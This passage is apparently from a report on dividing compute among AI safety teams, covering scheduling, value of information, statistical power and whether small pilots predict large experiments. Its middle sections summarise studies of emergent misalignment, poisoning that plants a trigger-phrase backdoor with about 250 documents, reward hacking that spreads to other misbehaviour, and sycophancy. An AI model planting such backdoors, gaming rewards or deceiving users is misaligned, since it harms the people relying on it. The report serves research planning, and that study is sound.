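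Scheduling five experiments across 26 possible starting weeks involves 130 yes-or-no choices, which ordinary software can handle easily. Deciding which job goes on which node is much harder. Li and colleagues needed about five minutes to find the best way to rearrange jobs on 25 nodes, which involved 4,000 yes-or-no choices, and two days for 100 nodes. Alibaba therefore uses a faster approximate method. An organisation can also avoid solving the placement problem exactly, by planning the weeks with an integer program and leaving placement to the scheduler.

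Even the weekly plan may not need much optimisation. In simulations by Zachariadis and colleagues, simple scheduling rules, once tuned, came close to a benchmark calculated with complete information about every job. The simulations used American data and invented workloads because no British centre could release its records in time. British operators told the researchers that their own rules "work fairly well but we don't know how far from optimum".

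### When taking turns does not help

The two-quarter plan works because the teams bring 200 units of work and add no more until it is finished. If they brought 200 new units every quarter, the queue would grow by 100 units a quarter, and no order of turns could clear it. Waits get long even before that point. Kunkerkar's upper bound on the average wait grows in inverse proportion to spare capacity, so it is four times as high on a cluster that is 95% busy as on one that is 80% busy. An organisation with too many proposals still has to reject some of them. If it queues them all instead, some teams could wait forever without being told they were rejected.

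Some teams can't wait for a turn next quarter, such as a team that has to examine a model before its release. Operators usually let teams run urgent jobs sooner if they give up more of their share. The National Laboratory of the Rockies counts high-priority jobs on its Kestrel supercomputer at twice the normal rate. At that rate, E's experiment would use 20 units instead of 10, which E's share would cover. A would need 120 units, more than the whole cluster provides in a quarter.

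Small jobs can also keep large ones waiting indefinitely, because small jobs fit into whatever GPUs are free. *Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling* (Mamirov, 2025) simulated 1,000 jobs on 64 GPUs and found that simple scheduling rules left as many as 156 jobs waiting for more than half an hour. A new rule that raises a job's score as it waits reduced this to 12. But that rule also lowers the scores of jobs that need many GPUs by too much. With the default settings, an eight-GPU job ranks below a new one-GPU job of the same length even after its score has risen as far as waiting can raise it, so a steady supply of small jobs could block it forever.

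Operators of large machines do the opposite. On the Summit supercomputer, Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) treated jobs that needed at least 60% of the machine as if they had already waited 15 days, and jobs that needed more than 20% as if they had waited ten. Under the same rules, A would get the larger boost and B, C and D the smaller one. The scheduler also has to plan far enough ahead to reserve chips for a large job. Slurm plans only one day ahead by default, and SchedMD's *Scheduling Configuration Guide* advises operators to extend this to at least the longest time limit they allow, which for 45-day experiments would be at least 45 days.

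Favouring large jobs means running fewer jobs in total. TACC (2023) calculated that Frontera would complete 365 jobs a year, instead of about a million, if every job used the whole machine for a day. For safety teams, the right balance depends on how much they can learn from small runs while they wait for their turn.

A pool can also be too small to give an experiment a long enough turn. If the organisation had only 10 units a quarter, E could run in one quarter, but A would need the whole cluster for a year and a half. A could save its progress and continue each quarter, but the model it was studying might be obsolete before it finished. An experiment that needs more chips at once than the organisation owns can't run under any schedule. The organisation would have to rent more chips, borrow time on a larger machine, or choose a smaller experiment.

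## When a small experiment is worth nothing, and when it is not

An equal split is worth only 7 points in the five-team example because four of the teams learn nothing from 20 units. A supporter of equal shares could reply that real experiments are rarely like that, and that half an experiment usually teaches something. Economists and statisticians have studied the value of small experiments since the 1980s and found that it depends heavily on the decision the experiment informs.

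### Information that cannot change a decision

The value of information is the expected value of the best decision someone can make after seeing a result, minus the expected value of the best decision without it. If every possible result leads to the same decision, the value is zero.

Suppose a manager has to decide whether to deploy a safeguard that has a 30% chance of working. Deploying it is worth 10 points if it works and costs 10 points if it fails, because people will have relied on it. Not deploying is worth nothing. Without more evidence, the manager shouldn't deploy, since the expected value is −4. A test that gives the right answer with probability r (at least one half) is worth

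$$\max\big(0,\;10\times 0.3\,r-10\times 0.7\,(1-r)\big)=\max(0,\;10r-7)$$

A perfect test is worth 3 points, but one that is right 65% of the time is worth nothing. A pass on that test raises the chance that the safeguard works from 30% to 44%, but the manager needs more than 50% to deploy.

A team can make a weak test more accurate by repeating it. If each run is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, the manager should deploy only when passes outnumber failures by at least three.

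| Number of runs | Value (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.59 |
| 11 | 0.90 |
| 21 | 1.48 |
| Unlimited | 3.00 |

Nothing technical stops the team from running the test only once, but one or two runs are worthless because they can't produce a lead of three. Value per run peaks at about seven runs and then falls, so the return curve is S-shaped.

The value of a small experiment depends as much on the manager's starting belief as on the number of runs. If the safeguard had a 50% chance of working, a single run would be worth a full point, because any result would determine the decision. Small experiments are therefore most useful when the organisation is undecided.

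### Why returns can start at zero

Radner and Stiglitz (1984) showed that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. Let V(n) be the value of n units of information, with V(0) = 0 and slope V′(0) = 0. A large enough amount is worth something, so the slope must rise somewhere. Over that range, each unit is worth more than the one before, and the proof that equal shares are the most productive no longer holds.

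Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains why a small amount of information can be worthless. If someone has only a few sensible actions to choose from, each action is the best choice across a range of beliefs. When the current belief lies inside one of these ranges, information that moves it only slightly is worthless because the best action stays the same.

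Radner and Stiglitz assumed a finite number of possible states of the world and of possible results. In *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, Chade and Schlee (2002) note that these assumptions exclude most models in which people choose how much information to acquire. They give sufficient conditions for the same conclusion in a more general setting and discuss how difficult it is to guarantee that returns diminish everywhere.

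*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition that depends only on the experiment, roughly how fast it becomes informative as its size grows from zero. If that initial rate is zero, the first bit of information has no marginal value for anyone. If the rate is positive, then under general assumptions at least one decision-maker would benefit from the start. A manager who wants to know whether a small safety experiment is worthless may therefore have to look at both the experiment and the decision it would inform.

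### Statistical power

An experiment's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Researchers often choose a sample that gives 80% power and treat it as the minimum. With a fraction k of that sample, the power is

$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{k}\,(z_\alpha+z_\beta)-z_\alpha\big)$$

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, z_α sets the risk of a false alarm, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. In a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, half the sample gives 55% power and a quarter gives 34%. Power falls gradually as the sample shrinks, with no sudden cutoff.

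This can reverse the ranking of the allocations in the five-team example. Suppose each experiment is a noisy comparison, each team's minimum scale is the compute that gives 80% statistical power, and an experiment's value is proportional to its chance of detecting the effect.

| Cause of the minimum scale | Equal split | Proportional division | B and C at full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp threshold | 7 | 0 | 104 |
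| Noise, 5% risk of a false alarm | 124 | 137 | 104 |
| Noise, 0.1% risk of a false alarm | 78 | 95 | 104 |

At the usual 5% standard, both ways of spreading the compute are better than funding B and C. If the organisation accepts only a 0.1% risk of a false alarm, half-size experiments rarely meet the standard, and concentrating the compute is better again. The table doesn't include the false alarms that a looser standard allows. At 5%, an experiment on an idea that has no effect produces a false alarm one time in 20, so running more experiments produces more false alarms.

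Yang, Ham and Jasin (2026) show why proportional division does well with noisy experiments in *Minimizing Type 2 Errors in an Experiment-Rich Regime via Optimal Resource Allocation*. They divide a fixed sample among experiments to minimize the largest chance that any one of them misses a real effect. The best division gives each experiment a sample proportional to (σ/Δ)², where σ is its noise and Δ is the size of the effect it is meant to detect. The sample needed for 80% power is also proportional to (σ/Δ)², so every team gets the same fraction of what it needs.

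Yang and colleagues also warn that a small pilot underestimates the true variance more than half the time, and they recommend inflating the estimate before dividing the sample. A team that uses the estimate without adjusting it will often request too little compute.

### When small tests find most of the value

So far, each experiment has tested for an effect of a known size. But if a few ideas are vastly better than the rest, a small test may be enough to find them. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) study this possibility for A/B tests, in which a company compares users shown a new version of a product with users shown the old one.

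In their model, which *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* later built on, a firm divides a fixed pool of N users among untested ideas. Testing idea i on nᵢ users gives an estimate centred on the idea's true quality Δᵢ, with variance σ²/nᵢ. The firm then uses every idea whose expected quality, given the result, is positive.

Whether a small experiment is worth anything depends on how common extreme ideas are. Suppose the chance that an idea's quality exceeds a large number x is proportional to x^(−α). A lower tail coefficient α means that extremes are more frequent (fatter tails). If the average idea does slight harm, so that the firm rejects ideas by default, the dividing line is α = 3. Above 3, the first few users in a test have a marginal value of zero, and the firm should test only some of its ideas if N is small enough. Below 3, the first few users are extremely valuable,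 and the firm should test every idea. The third moment of quality, the average of its cubed size, is finite roughly when α is above 3.

An early draft, *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), gives a short argument for the number 3. Imagine a firm that runs small tests and adopts only ideas whose results are at least five standard errors above the mean. It will almost certainly catch every idea whose true quality is more than seven standard errors above it. As the standard error is σ/√n, the value of those ideas is proportional to

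$$\int_{7\sigma/\sqrt{n}}^{\infty}\delta\cdot\delta^{-(\alpha+1)}\,d\delta\;\propto\; n^{(\alpha-1)/2}$$

Returns diminish when the exponent is below 1, which happens exactly when α is below 3. If α is 2, value grows with the square root of n, so four quarter-size tests together produce twice as much value as one full-size test. If α is 5, value grows with n squared, and the four small tests produce only a quarter as much. This approximation applies to small samples. In very large tests, returns diminish however heavy or thin the tails are, because extra data only helps with ideas whose effects are so close to zero that a wrong decision loses little.

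Radner and Stiglitz reached the opposite conclusion about small amounts of information because their assumptions rule out fat tails. A small test can change a decision if it has some chance of revealing an enormous effect.

### Evidence from Bing and Netflix

Azevedo and colleagues estimated how common extreme effects are, using about 1,500 tests at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, with an average of about 20 million users each. For the main measure, how often users found what they were looking for, the middle half of the measured changes spanned 0.036%, while the largest was a gain of 1.5%.

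*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) gives a benchmark estimate of about 1.31 for the tail coefficient, far below the dividing line. The newsletter article *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes further results from the study. The top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains, and testing 20% more ideas of the same quality on the same number of users would have raised productivity by about 17%. The extra tests would have been profitable even with fixed costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars each per year.

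Engineering faults can produce a few extreme results that look like fat tails, so the researchers discarded every test that showed signs of problems. The choice of measure is a harder problem. In the 2018 draft, the estimated coefficients for two measures of long-run engagement were about 4 and 3.8, which would favour large tests. Engineers considered these measures more important but could rarely detect any change in them. Safety teams face a similar choice when they measure how often a model gives harmful answers today but care about what it will do after years of use. Azevedo and colleagues warn against extending the Bing results to very different settings, such as programmes to reduce poverty.

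Fat tails also affect how to read a small experiment. Most ideas do almost nothing, so a modest improvement is probably luck, while a huge one is probably real. In the 2019 overview, a firm that can adopt ideas for free should accept any result at least half a standard error above zero. If adopting an idea costs as much as a 0.01% gain is worth, the threshold rises to 2.4 standard errors, which is stricter than the usual 5% significance level. If safety research has tails like these, a manager should trust a dramatic result from a small run far more than a marginal one.

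Small experiments can be the better choice even when the quality of ideas has thin tails. In *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020) derived the exact return curve for ideas whose quality follows a normal distribution. It is S-shaped, as Radner and Stiglitz would expect. In their example, a firm can test a change in up to 1,000 of its business units, and a standard calculation for 80% power gives a sample of 890. But marginal returns stop increasing at 18 units, and according to their formula, value per unit is highest at about 38. If the firm had 23 similar ideas and tests had no other costs, testing each on 38 units would produce nearly eight times as much value as testing one idea on 890.

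The case for many more, smaller tests at Netflix also depends on thin tails, because *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* fitted normal distributions to past tests. The paper then added a fixed cost per test. Even at ten times a cost it considered economically significant, the best number of tests was several times what Netflix was running.

They also asked what would justify the usual rule of adopting an idea only if its result is statistically significant at the 5% level. The rule could be justified if putting an idea into practice cost as much as about a year's work by several engineers or data scientists, or if the firm weighed losses about 60 times as heavily as gains. Such a weighting would be unusual for a change to a streaming service, but less so for a safeguard whose failure could hurt people. They add that a conservative standard still suits experiments meant to teach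 researchers something, which describes much of safety research.

### Choosing the right small experiment

Whitmeyer argues that increasing returns come partly from how economists measure information. He measures an experiment's size by how far it moves beliefs on average, for example by how much it reduces uncertainty, and assumes the decision-maker picks the most useful experiment of each size. With that measure, returns never increase, and even the smallest amount of information has a positive marginal value.

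The proof relies on mixing two experiments of different sizes by tossing a coin to decide which to run. The mixture's average size and average value are each halfway between those of the two experiments. The best experiment of that middle size must be at least as valuable as the mixture, so the return curve never dips below a straight line between two of its points, which is what diminishing or constant returns means.

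In the safeguard example, a perfect test is worth 3 points. On average, a one-in-five chance of running it is worth 0.6 points and uses a fifth of the compute, whereas one or two runs of the weak test are worth nothing. The coin toss between the two groups of teams is better than proportional division for the same reason.

A team with a fixed share usually can't run such a lottery alone. If B has 20 units and wins a draw for its 50-unit experiment, someone else has to supply the other 30. An organisation that controls the whole budget can run the draw, and a team could do it alone if it could save or borrow compute. But if the organisation had only 40 units in total, no lottery would let B run its experiment.

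Mixing is easier for a team whose work has many parts. A team with ten safeguards to check and enough compute for two full checks can pick two at random, without borrowing. A team that needs one long training run gets either a complete result or none, and the lottery's average value matters little if the team only ever needs to answer one question.

A team can also design a small experiment that rarely finds anything but is conclusive when it does. Suppose a safeguard has a 70% chance of working, so the manager plans to deploy it. A brief search has a 20% chance of exposing a flaw if there is one, and never raises a false alarm. The search then has a 6% chance of preventing a failed deployment, so it is worth 0.6 points. Searches for failures can therefore be worth running at scales too small for a useful comparison of two training methods.

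Whitmeyer also considers the least useful experiment of each size, and finds that for nearly every starting belief, the first small amount of information from such an experiment is worthless. A team could easily end up near this case by spending a small budget confirming what everyone already expects.

We also can't use Whitmeyer's result to decide how to divide GPU-hours, because it measures information by changes in belief. Radner and Stiglitz had already noted that the marginal value of information depends on how we measure its quantity. Returns to compute would diminish from the start if each extra GPU-hour changed beliefs no more than the one before. This condition fails for a model that needs 16 chips to run, because the first 15 chips change nobody's beliefs.

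### What safety teams would have to measure

The decision an experiment is meant to inform is the easiest thing to record. Before the experiment starts, a team can write down what the organisation would do without it, how confident people are in that choice, and what result would change it. If no result from a 20-unit run could change the decision, the run has no value for making it. The team can then estimate the noise by repeating a run, keeping in mind that small pilots tend to underestimate it.

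The tails are much harder to estimate. An organisation that runs five experiments a quarter would need 75 years to collect as many as Azevedo and colleagues had. Several organisations could pool their records, including failed experiments, but only if they agreed on a common scale for value. They would also have to separate ideas that had looked promising from those that had looked weak, because a mixture would describe neither group. Until somebody collects this data, nobody can say whether safety research has tails as fat as Bing's. A few striking discoveries wouldn't show this, since people remember those and forget the rest.

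Even with good data, safety experiments would be only loosely comparable to product tests. Each extra user makes an A/B test more precise by a predictable amount, but extra runs on a small model may not help if only larger models show the behaviour. Netflix can also tolerate wrong decisions because most have small effects, whereas one badly tested safeguard could do more harm than many good ones prevent.

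Running many small tests also requires enough ideas and people with time to test them. The Netflix researchers caution that the average idea may get worse as a firm tests more of them. For safety teams, staff time may be scarcer than ideas. If an experiment takes a team a quarter to prepare regardless of its size, five teams can run only five experiments a quarter, and making them much smaller would leave chips idle.

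## Which safety experiments need large scale, and whether pilots predict them

The total compute a safety experiment needs depends largely on what the team does to the model. Training a model from scratch can take thousands of times as many GPU-hours as fine-tuning an existing one. The number of chips a team needs at once depends more on the model's size, even for a short run. Some recent safety studies look too large for a small team to run only because they need many chips for a few hours.

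### Fine-tuning large models

Emergent misalignment seemed to have a clear minimum scale. Among Schreiber and Goldstein's models, it appeared consistently after training on insecure code only in those with more than 200 billion parameters. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in OpenAI's models. After fine-tuning, weaker models gave almost no misaligned answers, while GPT-4o gave them about 20% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 50%.

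Much smaller models show the effect when trained on other data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 of their models became misaligned on the main test, although that test's questions about harm overlap with the training topic. Betley and colleagues cite work in which Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in chat models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. Between 27% and 35% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, depending on the training topic.

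The apparent threshold also depended partly on the answer format. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers in the form of Python code, misalignment rose in every model they had trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected.

Larger models still tend to become more misaligned. The correlation between size and severity in Schreiber and Goldstein's study was 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice, so a small model can show that the effect exists but not how severe it would be in a large one. The type of misbehaviour may also differ. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misaligned answers could differ greatly across eight specific behaviours, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

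None of these experiments takes many GPU-hours. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) used eight H100 GPUs for full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, of a 32-billion-parameter model. Low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, needed only one GB10, a chip NVIDIA makes for desktop machines.

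Schreiber and Goldstein used the low-rank method throughout. Their largest model has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes each, these take up about 1,340 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 17 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. But the training was a single pass over 5,400 code examples. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). If each example has 1,000 tokens and an H100 performs 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, the run takes about 15 GPU-hours. Even if repeated runs, testing and idle time multiplied that by 100, the study would use less than a sixth of a unit. A team with an equal share of 20 units could easily run it, as long as the scheduler allocated enough chips at once.

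### Training from scratch

Experiments on what a model learns from its original training data are more expensive, because each version needs its own training run. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models to find out how many harmful documents it takes to plant a hidden fault, in this case producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. The models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, with half and double that amount as variations at the two smaller sizes. The same rule of thumb gives these estimates of the compute:

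| Parameters | Runs | Estimated GPU-hours for all runs |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 27 | 900 |
| 2 billion | 27 | 10,500 |
| 7 billion | 9 | 37,000 |
| 13 billion | 9 | 127,000 |

With 250 harmful documents, the fault appeared at every size. With 100, the researchers saw no successful case.

The whole study would take about 17.5 units, less than an equal share in the five-team example. The nine largest runs account for nearly three quarters of that, and they confirmed what the smaller runs had shown. The other 63 runs would fit in a five-unit pilot.

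That pilot would have worked only because it covered several sizes. A small run can predict a large one only if the team knows which quantity to hold constant, and earlier researchers had assumed it was the percentage of training data that an attacker must control. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens but 0.00016% of the largest's. A team that tested only 600-million-parameter models and assumed a fixed percentage would have predicted that attacking the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 22 times as many documents.

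Souly and colleagues also studied a different fault using less compute. They resumed training a public model with 6.9 billion parameters from a copy saved halfway through, and added harmful documents from there. The number of harmful documents again mattered more than their percentage of the training data. Other teams can use this method whenever a developer publishes intermediate copies of a model.

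The shortcut of starting from a half-trained model doesn't help with filtering, which removes dangerous material from the data before training starts. The half-trained model may already have learned that material, so a fair comparison needs two models trained from scratch, one with the filter and one without. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering as a safeguard for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify.

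The compute needed for that comparison depends on the amount of training text. Training a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 4,100 GPU-hours at 20 tokens per parameter, but about 146,000 on 5 trillion tokens. Two models trained on 5 trillion tokens each would need 29 units, more than an equal share. A smaller pair would need less compute, but if neither model could learn the dangerous material well enough to use it, the comparison wouldn't show whether the filter works.

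### Reinforcement learning and interpretability

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to exploit loopholes in its production coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes, but misbehaved inconsistently in other situations.

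The effect of size depended on how the models learned about the loopholes. When the researchers described the loopholes in the prompt, the highest combined misalignment score they listed was 4.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for the 32-billion one. When the models had read about the loopholes in synthetic documents, the smaller model scored 12.8% and 10.0% in two runs, and the larger one scored 6.3% and 5.7%. The other two models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, never learned to exploit the loopholes from documents alone.

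Golechha and colleagues had neither Anthropic's training tasks nor its models, so they can't tell whether size explains the weaker result. They suggest that larger models and tasks that are harder to memorise might produce a stronger effect. A failed pilot of this kind is poor evidence that the full experiment would fail. More compute may not help if the team lacks access to a company's training methods.

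Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, can get clear results from small models. Haseeb and Tahir looked for the parts of their 3-billion-parameter model that caused its misalignment. They ranked 368 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, in each of three fine-tuned versions. Three heads were among the top five in every version. Replacing each version's top five with the same heads from before fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 39% to 23% for medical advice, 51% to 13% for financial advice and 42% to 11% for sports advice.

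These heads belong to one model architecture, however, so a team would have to repeat the search in a larger model. It would also have to train new sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into a dictionary of more understandable features. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a method by Casademunt and colleagues that uses such dictionaries to reduce emergent misalignment about tenfold. People have to interpret the features in each new dictionary. A pilot on a small model can therefore test the method, but it can't produce the dictionary for a large one.

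### Weak models supervising strong ones

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers have long used pairs of models to study this problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025) traces several of these ideas to 2018, including recursive reward modelling, in which models trained on human preferences help to train more capable ones, and debates between AI systems. In later work on weak-to-strong generalisation, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones to see whether the strong models could outperform their supervisors. Training on the weak labels brought out only part of the strong models' ability.

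Scalable oversight experiments need a gap in ability between two models more than any particular model size. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) measured how the outcome depends on that gap in four games, including Mafia and Debate. Each model has a rating, like a chess player's, that changes with its general ability. The rating stays flat while the model is too weak to play, rises in a straight line as it improves, and flattens again once it has mastered the game. A pilot that used only models too weak to play would show no trend. A team that extended the rising line past the point of mastery would overestimate how well more capable models could play.

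### Fitting a scaling law

A scaling law describes how a result changes with size. Researchers fit it to small runs and extend it to predict a large one. The usual form is a power law, which becomes a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales:

$$B=a\,N^{\alpha}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \ln B=\ln a+\alpha\ln N$$

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) applied this to public data from Howe and colleagues, who had trained spam classifiers to resist attacks. N is the number of parameters, and B is the extra training compute needed to reduce the attack success rate to 10% or less.

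The smallest model, with 7.6 million parameters, needed extra training worth about 0.3% of its original training compute. The largest, with 2.6 billion, needed about 0.03%. All the models had originally trained on the same amount of text, so the largest had used about 340 times as much compute as the smallest. Its extra training therefore took about 34 times as much, and the slope between these two points is

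$$\alpha\approx\frac{\ln 34}{\ln 340}\approx 0.60$$

Canale's fit to 16 runs at eight sizes also gives 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. When the largest model was left out, the fit still predicted its cost within the margin of error. With only the four smallest sizes, the estimate was much less certain. The last column below shows what each fit predicts for a model 100 times larger.

| Sizes used | Exponent (95% interval) | Predicted increase in extra training compute |
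|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) | 16 times (7 to 36) |
| Four smallest | 0.25 (−0.37 to 0.87) | 3 times (0.2 to 55) |

The second prediction is almost useless for planning a budget. Even the first depends on the training method, which varied with model size. The smallest model went through 60 rounds of extra training and the largest went through five. Canale notes that this difference probably raised the small models' costs and made the exponent look lower than it is.

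### When extrapolation fails

A power law can fit small models well and still give wrong predictions for large ones. Canale proved that if a quantity is a sum of several power laws, its slope on a log-log plot never falls as models grow, so a fit to small models underestimates the slope for large ones. Suppose the work needed to make a model safe is 9x^0.4 + x^1.2, where x is the model's size relative to the smallest one tested. The slope at the smallest size is 0.48, which predicts 91 units of work for a model 100 times larger. The true figure is 308, mostly from the faster-growing term.

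Scaling exponents also differ between safety problems. In a second study, Canale fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and measured how the compute needed to correct each problem changed with model size. The exponent was −0.05 for false answers and 0.89 for sycophancy, although the second estimate was too uncertain to classify. A pilot on one problem is therefore a poor guide to the compute needed to fix another.

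Some trends reverse between small and large models. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes models that became more willing to comply with harmful requests after repeated training on their own answers. The increase grew with model size and reached about 65 percentage points in a model with 32 billion parameters. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion, became slightly less compliant, partly because it had been more compliant to begin with. A team that piloted only the smallest model would have predicted the wrong direction for the larger ones.

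Canale cites an older finding that fine-tuning on human ratings reduced the general abilities of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but improved those of models with 13 and 52 billion.

Even a pilot that uses the right model can miss an effect if it stops training too early. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the 671-billion-parameter model had learned 93% of the insecure-code task after eight of 40 training steps but showed almost no misalignment, which rose sharply only later in training.

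Later training can also weaken an effect. When Souly and colleagues continued training their 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean text, the planted fault slowly faded. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed in the harmful documents, though all versions of the model had looked equally affected before the clean training. A pilot that ends before this stage can't predict what will remain in a finished model.

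### Whether small runs rank the options correctly

A manager often needs to know only which of two options is better, and that can be easier to predict than the size of the difference. AI companies already rely on this when they use small models to choose training data for large ones. *DataDecide* (2025) tested the practice by training models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 collections of text. It then measured how accurately results from the smaller models predicted which collections would work best at the largest size. Results on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, took much less compute to predict than results on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and results on some other tests were hard to predict at every size.

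Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, found that the predictions of small and large models generally correlate highly across different choices of training data. Even a high correlation leaves room for mistakes. If small-run and large-run scores follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, a small run puts two randomly chosen options in the right order with probability

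$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

If pilot and full-scale results are jointly normal, a pilot ranks two randomly chosen options correctly 86% of the time when the correlation between the results is 0.9, 80% when it is 0.8 and 67% when it is 0.5. Most of the mistakes are between options that are close together, so they matter less than the percentages suggest.

The training settings can also change the ranking. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that minor changes to those settings could reverse which dataset looked better. They criticise the common practice of using identical settings for every dataset to make the comparison fair. A team that pilots two safeguards should therefore tune the settings for each one separately before comparing them, even though this takes more compute.

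All of these studies compare training data, and most of the DataDecide tests measure knowledge and reasoning. The studies support using pilots to rank similar options, but they don't show how often a safety pilot would be right.

### Which teams should run pilots

The studies suggest the following answers for the main kinds of experiment.

| Experiment | What sets the minimum scale | What a small pilot can predict |
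|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to study broad misbehaviour | Enough chips to hold the model | Often whether the effect exists, but not its severity |
| Counting harmful documents | Training from scratch at several sizes | The number needed, at least up to 13 billion parameters |
| Filtering training data | GPU-hours for full training runs | Little, unless the small model can learn the filtered material |
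| Reinforcement learning in production | Capable models and realistic tasks | Little if the pilot finds nothing |
| Interpretability | New work for each model | Whether the method works |
| Weak models supervising strong ones | A gap in ability | Results within the range already measured |

Teams most clearly need many GPU-hours when they have to train realistic models from scratch or reproduce effects that arise only in production-scale training. Studying behaviours that appear only in very large models also requires a minimum number of chips, but the team may need them for only a few hours. Much fine-tuning and interpretability work needs less compute than it appears to, because a smaller model or better-chosen data and questions can give the same answer.

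The break-even of 0.59 from the staged-funding example assumed that the pilots for A, B and C were either all informative or all useless. The teams could be doing different kinds of work, so the manager should decide about each pilot separately. One informative pilot is enough to make staging worthwhile. The organisation averages 104 points if it funds B and C without pilots, compared with 120.5 if it pilots only A, 114.5 if it pilots only B, and 110.5 if it pilots only C.

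A misleading pilot does more damage than a useless one. If A's pilot always pointed the wrong way, a manager who trusted it would average only 54.5 points. If the pilot is right with probability r, whether or not the idea is sound, piloting A alone is worthwhile when

$$120.5\,r+54.5\,(1-r)>104,\qquad\text{that is, } r>0.75$$

A team can look for warning signs by splitting its five units across two or three model sizes. If the effect changes direction between sizes, or appears only at the largest, the manager shouldn't reject the full experiment because the smallest run failed.

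## Whether anyone can pick the best projects in advance

Concentrated allocation requires forecasting which experiments will be worth the most, while an equal split or a lottery doesn't. Research funders have made such forecasts for decades, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, has enough records to check them.

### Reviewers' scores and later results

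At the NIH, panels of scientists score each application, and the agency converts the scores into percentile ranks, where lower is better. It then funds applications roughly in that order until the money runs out. In 2015, two economists compared the ranks of more than 130,000 grants from 1980 to 2008 with the papers and patents they produced. They adjusted for field, year and the applicant's track record, because otherwise a panel that simply favoured famous scientists could seem good at judging projects. A rank about ten points worse was associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents.

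*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants that peer review ranked in the top 20%, since the NIH now seldom funds anything lower. Within that group, rank explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If the agency had money for half of these grants and chose by rank, a grant from the more cited half would have a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible rank, 17% produced no citations.

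The two results are compatible because grants vary so much. The average grant in the 2015 analysis led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574, so a 15% difference of about 44 citations is small compared with the variation between grants. A funder can learn something from ranks across thousands of grants, but very little from them about which of two good proposals will do better. A manager choosing between A, B and C has the harder task of comparing individual proposals.

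### Why funded grants give a distorted picture

Both analyses cover only grants that received money. Reviewers had already removed the applications they thought were weak, and scores look less predictive among the survivors than they would among all applicants. Statisticians call this range restriction. If r is the correlation within the selected group, and u is the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread within that group, the correlation among all applicants is

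$$\frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1+r^2(u^2-1)}}$$

Percentile ranks for all applications have a standard deviation of about 29, roughly 5.2 times the 5.6 in the group that Fang and colleagues studied. Correcting for this difference would raise a correlation of 0.09 within the group to about 0.4 across all applications. The correction assumes that the same linear relationship holds for every application, which nobody can check because the NIH never funded most of the rejected projects.

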